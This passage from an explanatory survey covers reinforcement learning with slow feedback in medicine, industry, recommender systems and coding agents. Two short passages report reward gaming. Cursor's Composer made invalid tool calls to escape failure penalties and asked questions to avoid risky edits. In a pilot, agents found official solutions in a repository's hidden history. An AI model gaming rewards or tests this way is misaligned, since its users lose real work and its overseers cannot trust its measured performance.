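Newer studies have the same difficulty. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee et al., 2026) evaluated language models that recommend sepsis treatment. For its main policy, the effective sample size was 1.9 out of 500 patients, and one patient carried two-thirds of the total weight. The paper's doubly robust and fitted Q estimates use the same predictions, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

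One proposed remedy is to ask experts how a patient would have done on a different treatment. In a sepsis simulator with 1,000 episodes, *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (2023) raised the effective sample size to 994 in the ideal case, but real doctors would have to guess at the answers.

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the tiny samples, but it can show improvements that aren't real. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), Rhee trained policies to choose drugs after a stroke, using 44,894 patients in a Korean registry. The reward depended mainly on disability three months later. When it also penalized early deterioration, the estimated gain over doctors was 0.0101 and looked convincing, with a p-value of 0.0002.

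Rhee then used a model to predict each patient's outcome from their condition before treatment, and subtracted that prediction from the reward. This shouldn't change how much better one treatment policy is than another, because both start with the same patients. But the estimated gain fell to 0.0025, which could easily be chance. The original gain apparently came from differences in how ill patients were rather than from treatment, even though the records described their condition in detail.

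Preparing the data can cause errors too. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) examined real insulin records divided into fixed time blocks like those in the sepsis studies. When a glucose reading and the insulin change that followed it fell in the same block, the change appeared to come first. This happened to over 70% of such pairs.

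They then trained policies on simulated diabetes patients, where they could compare predictions with what happened. On data in blocks of two or four hours, fitted Q-evaluation predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as good as the policies achieved. On data with the original timing, its predictions were reasonably accurate. This is encouraging for the method, although the simulation leaves out unrecorded parts of real care, such as conversations at the bedside.

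### Insulin reaches patients

Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare from 2016 to 2026. Forty-five relied entirely on historical records, and only three had tested a policy prospectively in people. Those three covered insulin, brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease and, in a 2026 pilot study, treatment for incontinence after prostate surgery.

*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used records of 12,981 hospital patients to build a model of how glucose responds to insulin, then trained a dosing policy in that model. The policy also learned to imitate doctors, which kept its doses within a reasonable range. This approach suits insulin better than sepsis treatment because staff measure glucose several times a day and don't have to wait 90 days for a result.

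The evaluation began with weighted importance sampling, which gave the policy a higher estimated value than the alternatives. An expert panel then compared the policy's doses with those of 15 doctors. Its doses differed from the panel's preferred doses by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior ones. Finally, endocrinologists assessed the policy's recommendations at the bedsides of 20 patients.

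Finally, 16 patients were treated under the system for five days. Doctors could overrule its recommendations but accepted 90.2% of them. Average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and the share of time in the target range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. No patient had a severe episode of low blood sugar.

There was no control group, however, and patients in a diabetes ward would probably have improved anyway. In a similar trial of 23 patients at the same hospital, average glucose fell from 11.3 to 7.9 mmol/L with a system that didn't use reinforcement learning. *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes that system. The system's best model, XGBoost, combines many small decision trees and had learned to predict doses from past records.

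This second system appears to be the one later tested in a randomised trial, *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025). The trial assigned 149 patients to the system's recommendations or to senior doctors for five days. Patients spent 76.4% of the time in the target range with the system and 73.6% with the doctors. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to 8.0 percentage points, which ruled out the 6-point disadvantage set as the trial's limit. The strongest trial in this line of work therefore seems to support learning from good doctors' doses, but it doesn't test whether reinforcement learning can improve on them.

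### From records to a limited trial

Records are most useful for deciding which policies not to try. An evaluator can check the effective sample size and run the same method on an obviously bad policy, such as never treating anyone. If that policy scores well, a good score for the new policy means very little. Gottesman and colleagues also advise staying close to what doctors already do and having clinicians examine the recommendations.

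The next step is silent running, in which the system makes recommendations on live data but staff don't see them. University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (2026) calls this a key initial step before use in patient care. The AI Clinician's developers planned to do this at two British hospital trusts before letting doctors see the recommendations, according to TrialX's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system*. Silent running can reveal missing data and show where the policy disagrees with staff, who can then explain their reasons. It can't show how patients would have fared on doses they didn't receive.

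Only a trial can show how well a new policy works in practice. The first trial should preferably be small, with random assignment and a person able to overrule the policy. A small trial can show whether staff will use the system and reveal common harms, but it usually can't measure a modest benefit. If a policy cut sepsis deaths from 22.5% to 20%, a trial would need about 2,100 patients in each group for the expected difference to equal two standard errors, and about twice as many for an 80% chance of detecting it.

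A shop can start with a less serious decision, such as how much milk to order. Each week, software could pick at random between the manager's order and the policy's, and log both orders and the odds of picking each. A festival can't affect a random pick, so the comparison is fair even if nobody records the festival.

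## Reinforcement learning in plants, fleets and supply chains

Companies have used learned policies to adjust cooling equipment, match drivers with passengers and order stock, in some cases for years. Each policy usually controls one recurring decision, rarely a whole operation, and most get feedback within minutes or days.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues listed nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning on real systems. The policy may have to be learned from fixed records, or from the few samples that a live system produces. It may have to handle many measurements and settings, conditions that are hidden or keep changing, and delays in sensors, equipment or rewards. It also has to stay within safety limits, act in real time, work toward goals that are not fully specified, and be understandable to the system's operators.

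*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020), a follow-up, built such obstacles into simulated tasks. Delays in observations and actions quickly worsened performance. Delayed rewards did less harm on all but one task, though in a real system they also mean that learning has to wait longer for feedback.

### Cooling data centres

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind began using neural networks to recommend settings for data-centre cooling, and reported a 40% cut in cooling energy. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), critics objected that the claim had not been peer reviewed and that nobody could reproduce it.

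Operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so the companies gave the system direct control. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe how it worked. Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and chose the one predicted to use the least energy within its safety limits. It ruled out actions whose predicted effects were uncertain, and the local control system checked each choice again. Operators could switch back to the old rules at any time.

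Efficiency was 12% better at launch and about 30% better nine months later. Both figures are relative to past performance, so other changes at the data centres could account for part of the gain.

It seems fair to call this reinforcement learning, because Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe the controller's core algorithm as similar to their own, which learns action values from experience. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count it as a confirmed use, because the controller may only have been planning with predictions.

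### Two buildings, with no simulator

Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane, applied the method at a university campus and in a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Their policy used 50 measurements to choose 12 settings for the cooling plant every five minutes. They had no accurate simulator and less than a year of records.

The records had little variety because the old controller followed fixed rules. Weather and demand were enough to predict energy use, so networks trained on these records often made no use of the actions. Their prediction errors looked fine, but such a network is useless for choosing an action. The engineers caught this with tests based on physics, such as checking how predicted energy use changed when they moved a water-temperature setting by half a degree. They also favoured data from the new policy's operation, which arrived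 at only about 300 samples a day.

To respect limits on future sensor readings, the policy considered 100,000 possible actions at each step and kept those that satisfied

$$\mu_c+\alpha\sigma_c\le u$$

Here $u$ is the limit, $\mu_c$ is the average prediction of several networks, and $\sigma_c$ measures how much their predictions differ. Suppose water must stay below 45°F, the average prediction is 44°F, and $\sigma_c$ is 0.8°F. With $\alpha=2$, the cautious estimate is 45.6°F, so the policy rejects the action. If no safe action remained, the old controller took over.

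Some actions take effect within minutes and others much later, so the team used rules of thumb to split the policy into two levels. The upper level made the slower decisions and the lower level made the faster ones. The team left out only the order in which the chillers took turns, because its time scale was too different from the others. Operators could change that order only every few weeks, and choosing it well meant predicting weeks ahead.

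For three months at each site, the new policy and the old controller ran the plant on alternate days. The team discarded data from the first two hours after each handover and compared the two controllers over hours with similar weather and demand. The policy used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and kept to the comfort limits about as often as the old controller.

This is a much better test than a before-and-after comparison, and Trane had already tuned the old rules, which made them harder to beat. But the savings were smaller in hot weather and at high demand, and the tests ran between seasons, so savings might be lower in a hot summer. The savings also cover only the cooling plant's own energy, and a change in water temperature can make fans elsewhere in the building use more.

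### With a simulator or from records

Meta trained its policy in a physics-based simulator of its data centres. According to Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024), a pilot that began in one region in 2021 cut the energy used by supply fans by 20% on average and water use by 4%. Fan power grows with roughly the cube of fan speed, so reducing airflow by about 7% is enough to save 20% of the energy. By 2024 Meta was extending the system to its other existing data centres.

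In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that good simulators of server rooms are too hard to build and that policies trained in them are hardly usable in real data centres. They trained their policy on operating records instead. To make up for the narrow data, their model includes a map of which cooling units affect which sensors, and a symmetry from physics. In 2,000 hours of tests at a commercial data centre, the policy cut cooling energy use by 14% to 21% without breaking a safety limit.

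Meta's pilot is a counterexample to Zhan and colleagues' general claim about simulators, but the control task was easier. Meta's policy set only the airflow, while a room like those they describe, with 11 cooling units, has 22 fan and valve settings.

### How building tests exaggerate savings

Most research on controlling buildings is never tested in a real building. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, found 638 papers on reinforcement learning without a field test and 16 with one. Model predictive control, the main alternative to reinforcement learning, uses a model of the building to plan ahead and replans as new measurements arrive.

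They reviewed 104 field papers on the two methods and judged that 71% used test procedures that could give unreliable results. In the rest, average cost savings were 13% in commercial buildings and 16% in homes. Only 13 of the 104 reported or discussed the cost of installing and running the system, so it is hard to tell whether the savings covered that cost.

A common mistake is to test a controller in a few rooms and count only those rooms' energy. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, simulate a cold week in a building where the new controller runs a quarter of the floor area. Heating that quarter costs $1.83 less, an 18% saving. But the cooler rooms draw heat from their neighbours, whose heating costs rise by $1.21, so the whole building saves $0.62, or 1.5%.

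Reinforcement learning also has to outperform the alternatives. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) found that, in a field test in a home, model predictive control did better than reinforcement learning once comfort was counted as well as energy.

### Balloons and plasma

Loon, an Alphabet project that provided internet access from stratospheric balloons, trained its steering policy in simulation. The balloons had no engines, so the policy steered them by making them rise or sink into winds that blew the right way. It could observe only part of the surrounding wind, so it also received forecasts and estimates of their uncertainty. In a 39-day test over the Pacific, reported in *Nature* in 2020, it kept a balloon near its target more of the time than the previous controller did. Alphabet closed Loon in 2021 because it saw no way to make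 the business viable.

In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported, also in *Nature*, that a policy trained in a simulator had controlled the plasma in a real fusion device in Lausanne. The policy adjusted the voltages of the magnetic coils 10,000 times a second, so it had to be a small network. The critic, which was needed only for training, was larger. In experiments, the policy held several plasma shapes, but these were demonstrations, not a long trial against the usual controller.

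### Matching drivers with riders

The Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi matches drivers to orders every two seconds. Each trip moves a driver to a place where the next trip may be easy or hard to find, so the nearest driver isn't always the best choice.

DiDi's system learns $V(s)$, a driver's expected income for the rest of the day from a given place and time. Leaving out some adjustments, it scores a trip from $s$ to $s'$ with fare $r$ as

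$$r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

This is the temporal-difference error from credit assignment. Suppose a driver in the centre can expect to earn another $60 today. With $\gamma=1$, a $20 trip to a quiet suburb where $V$ is $30 scores −$10. An $8 trip that ends in the centre, where $V$ will be $58, scores +$6, so the short trip is better. The real score also allows for cancellations and the distance to the pickup. DiDi's existing software then finds the set of matches with the highest total score, so the learned part supplies only the values.

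*Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022) reports that the system learns from live trips without prior training on historical data. The platform handles tens of millions of orders a day, so samples are plentiful. The system can update a value after a single trip because $V(s')$ estimates the reward from the rest of the day.

DiDi switched each of five cities between the old and new systems every three hours for two weeks. It couldn't assign half of a city's drivers to each system because both halves would compete for the same passengers. Driver income rose by an average of 1.3%, according to the survey. The larger cities gained more, and income in one small city fell by 0.7%. After full deployment in a major international city, a non-randomized comparison with other cities showed a 5.3% gain on a measure that DiDi doesn't disclose.

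*A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes reinforcement learning for the same decision at the American company Lyft.

### Ordering stock

Stock takes days or weeks to arrive and sell, so ordering decisions take longer to show results than cooling or dispatch decisions. Training can often avoid this wait because customer demand usually doesn't depend on how much the shop ordered. A simulator can therefore replay last year's demand with different orders and calculate the profit, though it needs a record of demand, not just sales.

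*Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023) tested policies trained this way at a large online retailer, in trials that lasted several months and covered thousands of products. The existing method was a *base-stock* rule, which orders enough to bring stock up to a target. In the first trial, the learned policy held 15.2% less stock with no significant change in reward. In two trials of a later version, reward rose by 3.5% and 2.7%, but stock also rose, by 11.1% and 3.3%. The change in stock in the first trial fell within the range that the newer simulator predicted, which is good evidence that it simulated stock levels realistically.

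Researchers have since built the older rules into the learned policies. Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025), in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, do this at Amazon, and Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepStock*, at Alibaba. In the Alibaba system, the network picks a target and the software calculates the order:

$$\text{order}=\max(\text{target}-\text{stock on hand or on its way},\;0)$$

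Under the base-stock formula, if the target for milk is 60 cartons, with 20 on the shelf and 15 on the way, the order is 25. Even a badly trained network that uses this formula will usually order less when there is more stock. The formula also made training easier to set up. According to the survey, one learning method needed 32 attempts at choosing its settings to beat a competing approach without the formula, and 7 with it.

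By October 2025 the policy was ordering all of the more than 100,000 products that Alibaba manages on its Tmall shopping site. In a 2024 pilot on hand-picked international products, it had cut the time that stock sat in warehouses by 9.5 days and reduced shortages. When it took over all international products in April 2025, the estimated reduction was one day, with no change in shortages. The rollout estimate used a simulation of the old policy, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the choice of favourable products for the pilot probably explains much of the gap.

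Alibaba estimates that it holds about 350 million yuan less stock, which saves it about 13 million yuan a year in the cost of capital.

### A hotel chain with 90-day episodes

The survey describes a Chinese budget hotel chain that had to learn how much to discount its rooms from real results because it had no simulator it trusted. Bookings for a given night open 90 days ahead, so one episode lasts 90 days.

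But each night is a separate episode and the episodes overlap, so after the first 90 days every hotel finishes one each day. The chain also kept the problem small by dividing the booking period into 10 stages, revenue so far into 11 levels and the average discount into three choices, which makes 330 values to learn. The initial estimates came from three months of past bookings. Managers could read the whole policy as a table, and a conventional optimiser turned the chosen discount into a number of rooms for each type of customer.

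In a 2015 pilot, the chain randomly picked five of ten candidate hotels in Shanghai and compared each with a weighted mix of other hotels. Revenue per available room rose by 11.8%, and the chain adopted the system. Five hotels are a small sample. Neighbouring nights also share holidays and events, so 100 overlapping episodes provide less information than 100 independent ones. A shop could still copy the idea by treating each product's weekly order as a separate episode, but not for decisions that affect the whole business, such as whether to take out a loan.

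### The dispute over chip layout

Google has also used reinforcement learning to design chips. The policy places large components on an empty layout one at a time, and a computer scores the finished layout. There is no live system to damage, and engineers check the design in the usual way before manufacture. Google says it has used the method in several generations of its AI chips.

Researchers dispute whether the method beats older ones. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared it with human designers, a standard placement program and simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a layout and mostly keeps the ones that help. Critics argue that the annealing baseline was weak. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) built a stronger one and published the code. This version runs several searches in parallel and favours the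 most successful.

Google's researchers replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that an earlier version of this assessment hadn't tested their method properly. They said it had skipped the training on previous chips, used much less computing, stopped training too early and relied on outdated designs. Skipping the earlier training is a serious flaw, since learning from past chips is the method's main claimed advantage. But Google's use of the method doesn't show that it beats a well-tuned search given the same amount of computing, and outsiders can't run that comparison on Google's confidential designs. The title of *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) suggests that other researchers still see matching human experts as an open problem.

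### The cases compared

| System | Time from decision to feedback | Source of training episodes | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | Minutes | Live operation | Before and after | 12% better efficiency, later about 30% |
| Campus and commercial building | Minutes to hours | Records and live operation | Alternate days for three months | 9% and 13% less energy |
| Meta data centres | Minutes to hours | Simulator | Pilot in one region | 20% less fan energy |
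| Data centre of Zhan and colleagues | Minutes | Records | 2,000 hours of operation | 14–21% less cooling energy |
| Loon | Minutes to hours | Simulator | 39 days over the Pacific | More time near the target |
| Fusion plasma | Under a millisecond | Simulator | Demonstrations | Held several plasma shapes |
| DiDi | Length of a trip | Live operation | Three-hour switches in five cities | 1.3% more driver income |
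| Online retailer | Days to weeks | Simulator built from records | Trials lasting months | Mixed |
| Alibaba | Days to weeks | Records | Pilot, then full rollout | Stock sits one or two days less |
| Hotel chain | Up to 90 days | Live operation | Five hotels against similar ones | 11.8% more revenue per room |
| Google chips | End of the layout | Computed score | Comparison with other methods | Disputed |

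The systems with slow feedback either replayed records in a simulator or, like the hotel chain, reduced the problem to a small table. Most of the others got feedback within hours. None of them had to learn hundreds of different decisions from one score at the end of a month, as an agent running the whole shop would. These results are much stronger evidence for letting that agent order the milk, within limits the manager sets, than for letting it run the business.

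Several of these systems did not use a simulator, so one isn't essential. It is more common to run the policy inside an older system that limits its choices and can take back control. DiDi kept its matching software, and Alibaba kept the structure of its ordering rule. This reduces the harm a bad policy can do, but it also limits the possible gains.

However, these shared features come from a list of successes, and failed projects may have had quick feedback and safety limits too. To find out which features matter, researchers would need a similar list of failures, which companies have little reason to publish. If 40 companies each tested a policy that made no difference, about one would see a statistically significant improvement by chance, and that company would be the most likely to write a paper.

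Almost all the confirmed deployments in the survey come from a few very large companies, which mostly measured their own results. Their live gains usually range from a fraction of a percent to a few percent, while studies that use only simulators or old records report tens of percent or more. The smaller figures are more believable, partly because a company inventing a success would probably claim a larger gain. Gains this small are worth having only at a large scale, since a 1% gain on a small shop's $400 monthly profit is $4, far less than the engineering would cost.

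Published accounts do report some setbacks. DiDi designed a way to prune its list of possible matches but didn't deploy it at large scale, because its systems couldn't easily supply the live performance data the method needed. Studies of classic ordering problems found that reinforcement learning often performed worse than specialised rules, even after extensive tuning.

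## Learning from live users when the outcome comes late

The hotel chain could learn from 90-day episodes because every hotel finished one each day. A popular app has far more episodes under way at once, and they cost the company almost nothing extra because users generate them by using the product. Cursor, which makes a code editor, gets over 400 million requests a day for its code-completion model, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain. At that rate, 25,600 requests arrive in about six seconds.

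Having more users doesn't make a late outcome arrive sooner. A programmer wants code that still works next year, and a streaming service wants to know whether listeners will still be coming back in two months. If the service waits to find out, it meanwhile makes recommendations with a policy that has learned nothing from the new data.

### Rewarding a prediction

A *surrogate outcome* is an early measurement used to predict an outcome that arrives much later. Medical trials use blood pressure this way because waiting for heart attacks takes years. A *surrogate index* combines several early measurements into one prediction.

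Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, used a surrogate index to decide which digital subscribers of *The Boston Globe* should get a discount, when the aim was to maximise revenue over several years. The method works like this:

1. Take records of earlier subscribers whose long-term revenue is known. Train a model to predict that revenue, $Y$, from early signals $S$ (six months of reading and payments) and the subscriber's characteristics $X$: $\tilde Y=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S,X]$.
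2. Offer the discount to randomly chosen current subscribers and record the same early signals.
3. Use the prediction $\tilde Y$ as the reward, and learn which subscribers to offer a discount.
4. Keep some randomness in later offers. As the real long-term outcomes arrive, compare them with the predictions and retrain the model.

In the first trial, the newspaper cut the price from $6.93 a week to $4.99 for eight weeks, which cost it $15.52 for every subscriber who would have paid full price anyway. A policy trained on predicted long-term revenue did about as well as one trained on actual long-term outcomes, and better than one trained on short-term measures. Yang and colleagues estimate that their approach earned the newspaper an extra $4 million to $5 million over three years.

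Besides a fair trial, the method needs two assumptions, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) calls surrogacy and comparability. *Surrogacy* means that once you know the early signals and the subscriber's characteristics, knowing whether the subscriber got the discount doesn't help you predict the late outcome. *Comparability* means that the early signals predict the late outcome the same way in the old records as in the trial. Yang and colleagues prove that choosing a policy requires a bit less. The predictions can be wrong about how much better one offer is than another, as long as they are right about which is better for each kind of subscriber.

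To see how the method can fail, suppose a news app uses a visit in the first week to predict whether a reader will still subscribe after a year. A new policy sends daily alerts, which get more readers to visit but annoy them.

| | Old policy | Prediction for new policy | Actual result of new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who visit in the first week | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Visitors who still subscribe after a year | 60% | 60% | 40% |
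| Other readers who still subscribe | 20% | 20% | 15% |
| All readers who still subscribe | 40% | 52% | 35% |

Under the old policy, most readers who visited were keen and likely to stay. The alerts bring in less keen readers without making them keener, so a visit is now a weaker sign that a reader will stay. The surrogate index predicts a gain of 12 percentage points, but the app loses 5. Statisticians call such a reversal the *surrogate paradox*. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that unrecorded differences between people, such as how keen they are, can cause it even when the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early one.

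Reinforcement learning makes this failure more likely because it searches for whatever raises the prediction, and alerts are an easy way to do that. Retraining the model on the real outcomes would correct the value it assigns to alerts, but the policy would already have been sending them for a year. The policy may also then find another way to raise the corrected model's prediction without improving the real outcome.

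### Sixty days of podcast listening

Spotify, the audio streaming service, has published the most detailed account of this approach in a large product. It used to recommend the podcasts that a user was most likely to try. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, multiplied that probability by the listening days expected to follow:

$$\text{score}=P(\text{listens}\mid\text{recommended})\times(1+\text{expected return days})$$

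Return days are the days in the next 59 when the user comes back to the show. If a celebrity interview has a 10% chance of a listen and one expected return day, it scores 0.10 × (1 + 1) = 0.2. A history series with a 6% chance and five expected return days scores 0.06 × (1 + 5) = 0.36, so it ranks higher even though fewer people will try it.

In a test that gave each user one recommendation, the new score changed which show was recommended to many users. Those users spent 81% more minutes over 60 days listening to the recommended show, although fewer of them tried it. A nine-week test then changed one row of recommendations on the home screen. In the eighth week, total podcast listening was 1.7% higher than in the control group. This smaller increase is more important because it accounts for any other listening that the recommended shows displaced.

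A recommendation's score counts only listening to the recommended show. When Maystre and colleagues instead counted all of a user's podcast listening, the standard error was over 350 times larger. Because standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, this broader measure would need more than 120,000 times as much data to be as precise.

The narrower measure assumes that people who find a show through a recommendation return to it as often as those who find it by searching. Maystre and colleagues checked this surrogacy assumption against the real 60-day results and found that the predictions were almost perfectly calibrated.

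However, the method couldn't evaluate a new show until 60 days after people had discovered it. McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023), in *Impatient Bandits*, removed most of this delay by using each day's listening as it came in. From older shows, their model learns the average listening pattern $\mu$, how the days vary together across shows, $\Sigma$, and how much individual listeners vary, $V$. After it has seen the first $\ell$ days of one listener's activity $z$, it updates the show's expected pattern to

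$$\mu'=\mu+\Sigma_{:,1:\ell}\,(\Sigma_{1:\ell,1:\ell}+V_{1:\ell,1:\ell})^{-1}(z_{1:\ell}-\mu_{1:\ell})$$

The last bracket is the difference between the listening so far and the model's prediction. The terms before it convert that difference into a change in the forecast for all days, including those still to come. If listeners vary a lot, $V$ is large and one person's activity changes the forecast very little.

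For a show with very many listeners, eight days of data explained half of the variation in long-term listening, and a month explained 95%. In simulations with real listening records, a system that only counted whether people came back the next day did well for about a month, then settled on the wrong shows and stopped improving. A system that waited for complete results learned nothing for the first 60 days, while the one with daily updates performed nearly as well as a system that had all 60 days of data immediately.

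*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-month test of the daily updates on Spotify users. For recently released shows, each recommendation led to over 50% more listening days in the following 60 days. Across all shows, the gain was 7%, with slightly fewer first listens. Spotify then adopted the method for podcast recommendations worldwide.

The gain for new shows is so large partly because the older method gave every new show the same default value. Podcasts also suit surrogates unusually well, because the early signal is of the same kind as the late outcome, and the model can learn how the two are related from hundreds of older shows.

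### Video recommendations and code suggestions

YouTube used reinforcement learning for recommendations before Spotify did. In a 2019 paper, its researchers described a system that learned from the logs of older recommenders, using off-policy weights to correct for what those recommenders tended to show. In a live test, the correction nearly tripled the number of videos suggested from outside the historically top ranks, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*. A further correction, for recommending several videos at once, raised watch time by 0.85%. According to the survey, the YouTube paper did not separately measure how much of the benefit came from taking later recommendations into account.

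Newer recommenders still use this approach. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) multiplies the weights over several steps of a session, but limits the number of steps to control the noise.

Cursor updates its models from live use much faster. Its completion model, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts it by pressing a key. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

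$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

so the model should make a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%.

Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release an updated model and collect the data for the next update. Its new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Together, these changes imply about 1% more accepted suggestions, so the main benefit was fewer interruptions.

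Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that works as a coding agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects billions of tokens from users' interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, and tests it before release. The short cycle keeps the training data nearly on-policy. In live comparisons, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

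Composer also learned to exploit the reward. Cursor had been discarding attempts with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to avoid the penalty for failure by making invalid calls when it was likely to fail. At another point, it avoided risky edits by asking the user questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. When monitoring showed that the model was making fewer edits, Cursor changed the reward.

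Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get something done. This is true of failures that users notice quickly, but an edit can also stay in the code because nobody has looked at it closely, and it may cause a fault three months later. Whether an edit stays in the code is itself a surrogate, and Jackson and colleagues do not report how well it predicts whether the code works months later.

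Other developers can now build a similar loop. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes software that collects users' acceptances and rejections, computes rewards from them and sends updated parameters back to the live agent.

Feedback on Composer's suggested edits usually arrives within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer as agents take on longer jobs, but clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Longer attempts also make credit assignment harder. Attempts by the later Composer 2.5 could run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so Cursor added written feedback to that model's training.

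### Agents that keep their files and history

People who use an agent every day often give it one task after another in the same session. The agent keeps its files and conversation history, including any mistakes in them, whereas most training and testing starts each task afresh. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to 20 tasks in a row on a simulated phone, or up to 40 problems from one software repository, and compared the results with those for the same tasks done in separate sessions.

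Averaged over three sets of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within two percentage points of their usual success rates, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points. Consistency fell more widely, with the share of tasks a model solved in every repeated run dropping in eight of nine comparisons. GPT-5.4's average on the software problems fell by only 0.2 points, but the share it solved in all three runs fell by 7.6. This can happen because an agent that solves each task half the time has the same average as one that always solves the same half of the tasks. The first agent, however, solves a given task in all three runs only 12.5% of the time.

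The agents saved effort by reusing their earlier work, but sometimes repeated its faults. One agent wrote a script that stopped after fetching 130 contacts, then used it in later tasks without checking whether there were more. Runs using scripts with fixed limits succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs using scripts that checked they had everything, though the tasks may have differed in other ways too. Letting the agents keep more of their history worsened results on the software tasks for all three models.

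To train for these conditions, Froger and colleagues gave a 30-billion-parameter model a saved session of about 100,000 tokens, full of its own earlier successes and failures, and had it continue with six new tasks. The reward for task $i$ also depends on the later tasks:

$$R_i=0.85\,r_i+0.15\cdot\frac{1}{6-i}\sum_{j=i+1}^{6}r_j$$

where $r_i$ is the score on the task itself, and the last task counts only its own score. Suppose the faulty contacts script is good enough for the first task but causes two of the next five to fail. The first task then earns 0.94 instead of 1. That is a small penalty, and Froger and colleagues found that counting later tasks added only a little to the results.

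They trained only on simulated phone tasks, but the biggest gains were on the software problems:

| Training | Separate sessions | One long session |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 45.8% | 25.6% |
| Single tasks | 46.3% | 24.4% |
| Single tasks after a saved session | 47.6% | 41.3% |
| Six tasks in a row, no saved session | 47.6% | 36.9% |
| Six tasks in a row after a saved session | 48.0% | 42.0% |

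Practising after a long, messy history accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Adding the sequence of six tasks raised success by only 0.7 points, well within the margin of error, but the model also produced 21% to 41% less text across the three sets of tasks.

Although the agent works without resets in this training, the trainer still has to restore each saved session eight times to compare eight continuations. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) points out that real phones are hard to restore, because a full reset takes several minutes and nothing done on the phone itself can undo a social media post. Its training therefore only returned the phone to the home screen after most episodes, with an occasional full reset to keep leftover changes from making the tasks trivial.

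When sessions continue across tasks, agents can also retain ways of cheating. In a pilot that Froger and colleagues excluded from their results, a badly configured repository let agents find the official solutions in its hidden history, and by the third task they succeeded every time. The same agents never found the trick in separate sessions, because each reset erased what they had discovered.

### Who pays for the experiments

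A policy can learn about an unfamiliar option only by giving it to someone, and in live training that person is a customer. A bad code change can waste an afternoon, while a poor podcast recommendation wastes a few seconds of scrolling. Even so, Spotify's test did not include recommendations made purely to learn about a show, because the teams running it had other priorities. A show with a few unlucky early results may therefore get too few listeners for the policy to correct its estimate of the show.

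Long jobs also supply far fewer episodes than Cursor collects from its users. Jackson and colleagues say that live rewards are noisy and that training needs large batches to make progress. If a thousand shop owners each let an agent run their business for a month, they would supply fewer than two batches of 512 episodes.

Early signals could shorten the wait for those results, but using them would first require records of similar jobs with known outcomes. Records from shops run by people might mislead, because an agent can produce the same early figures in a different way. For example, a healthy bank balance in the first week usually means good sales, but an agent could also have one because it stopped paying its suppliers.

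## Laboratory experiments and AI research as training tasks

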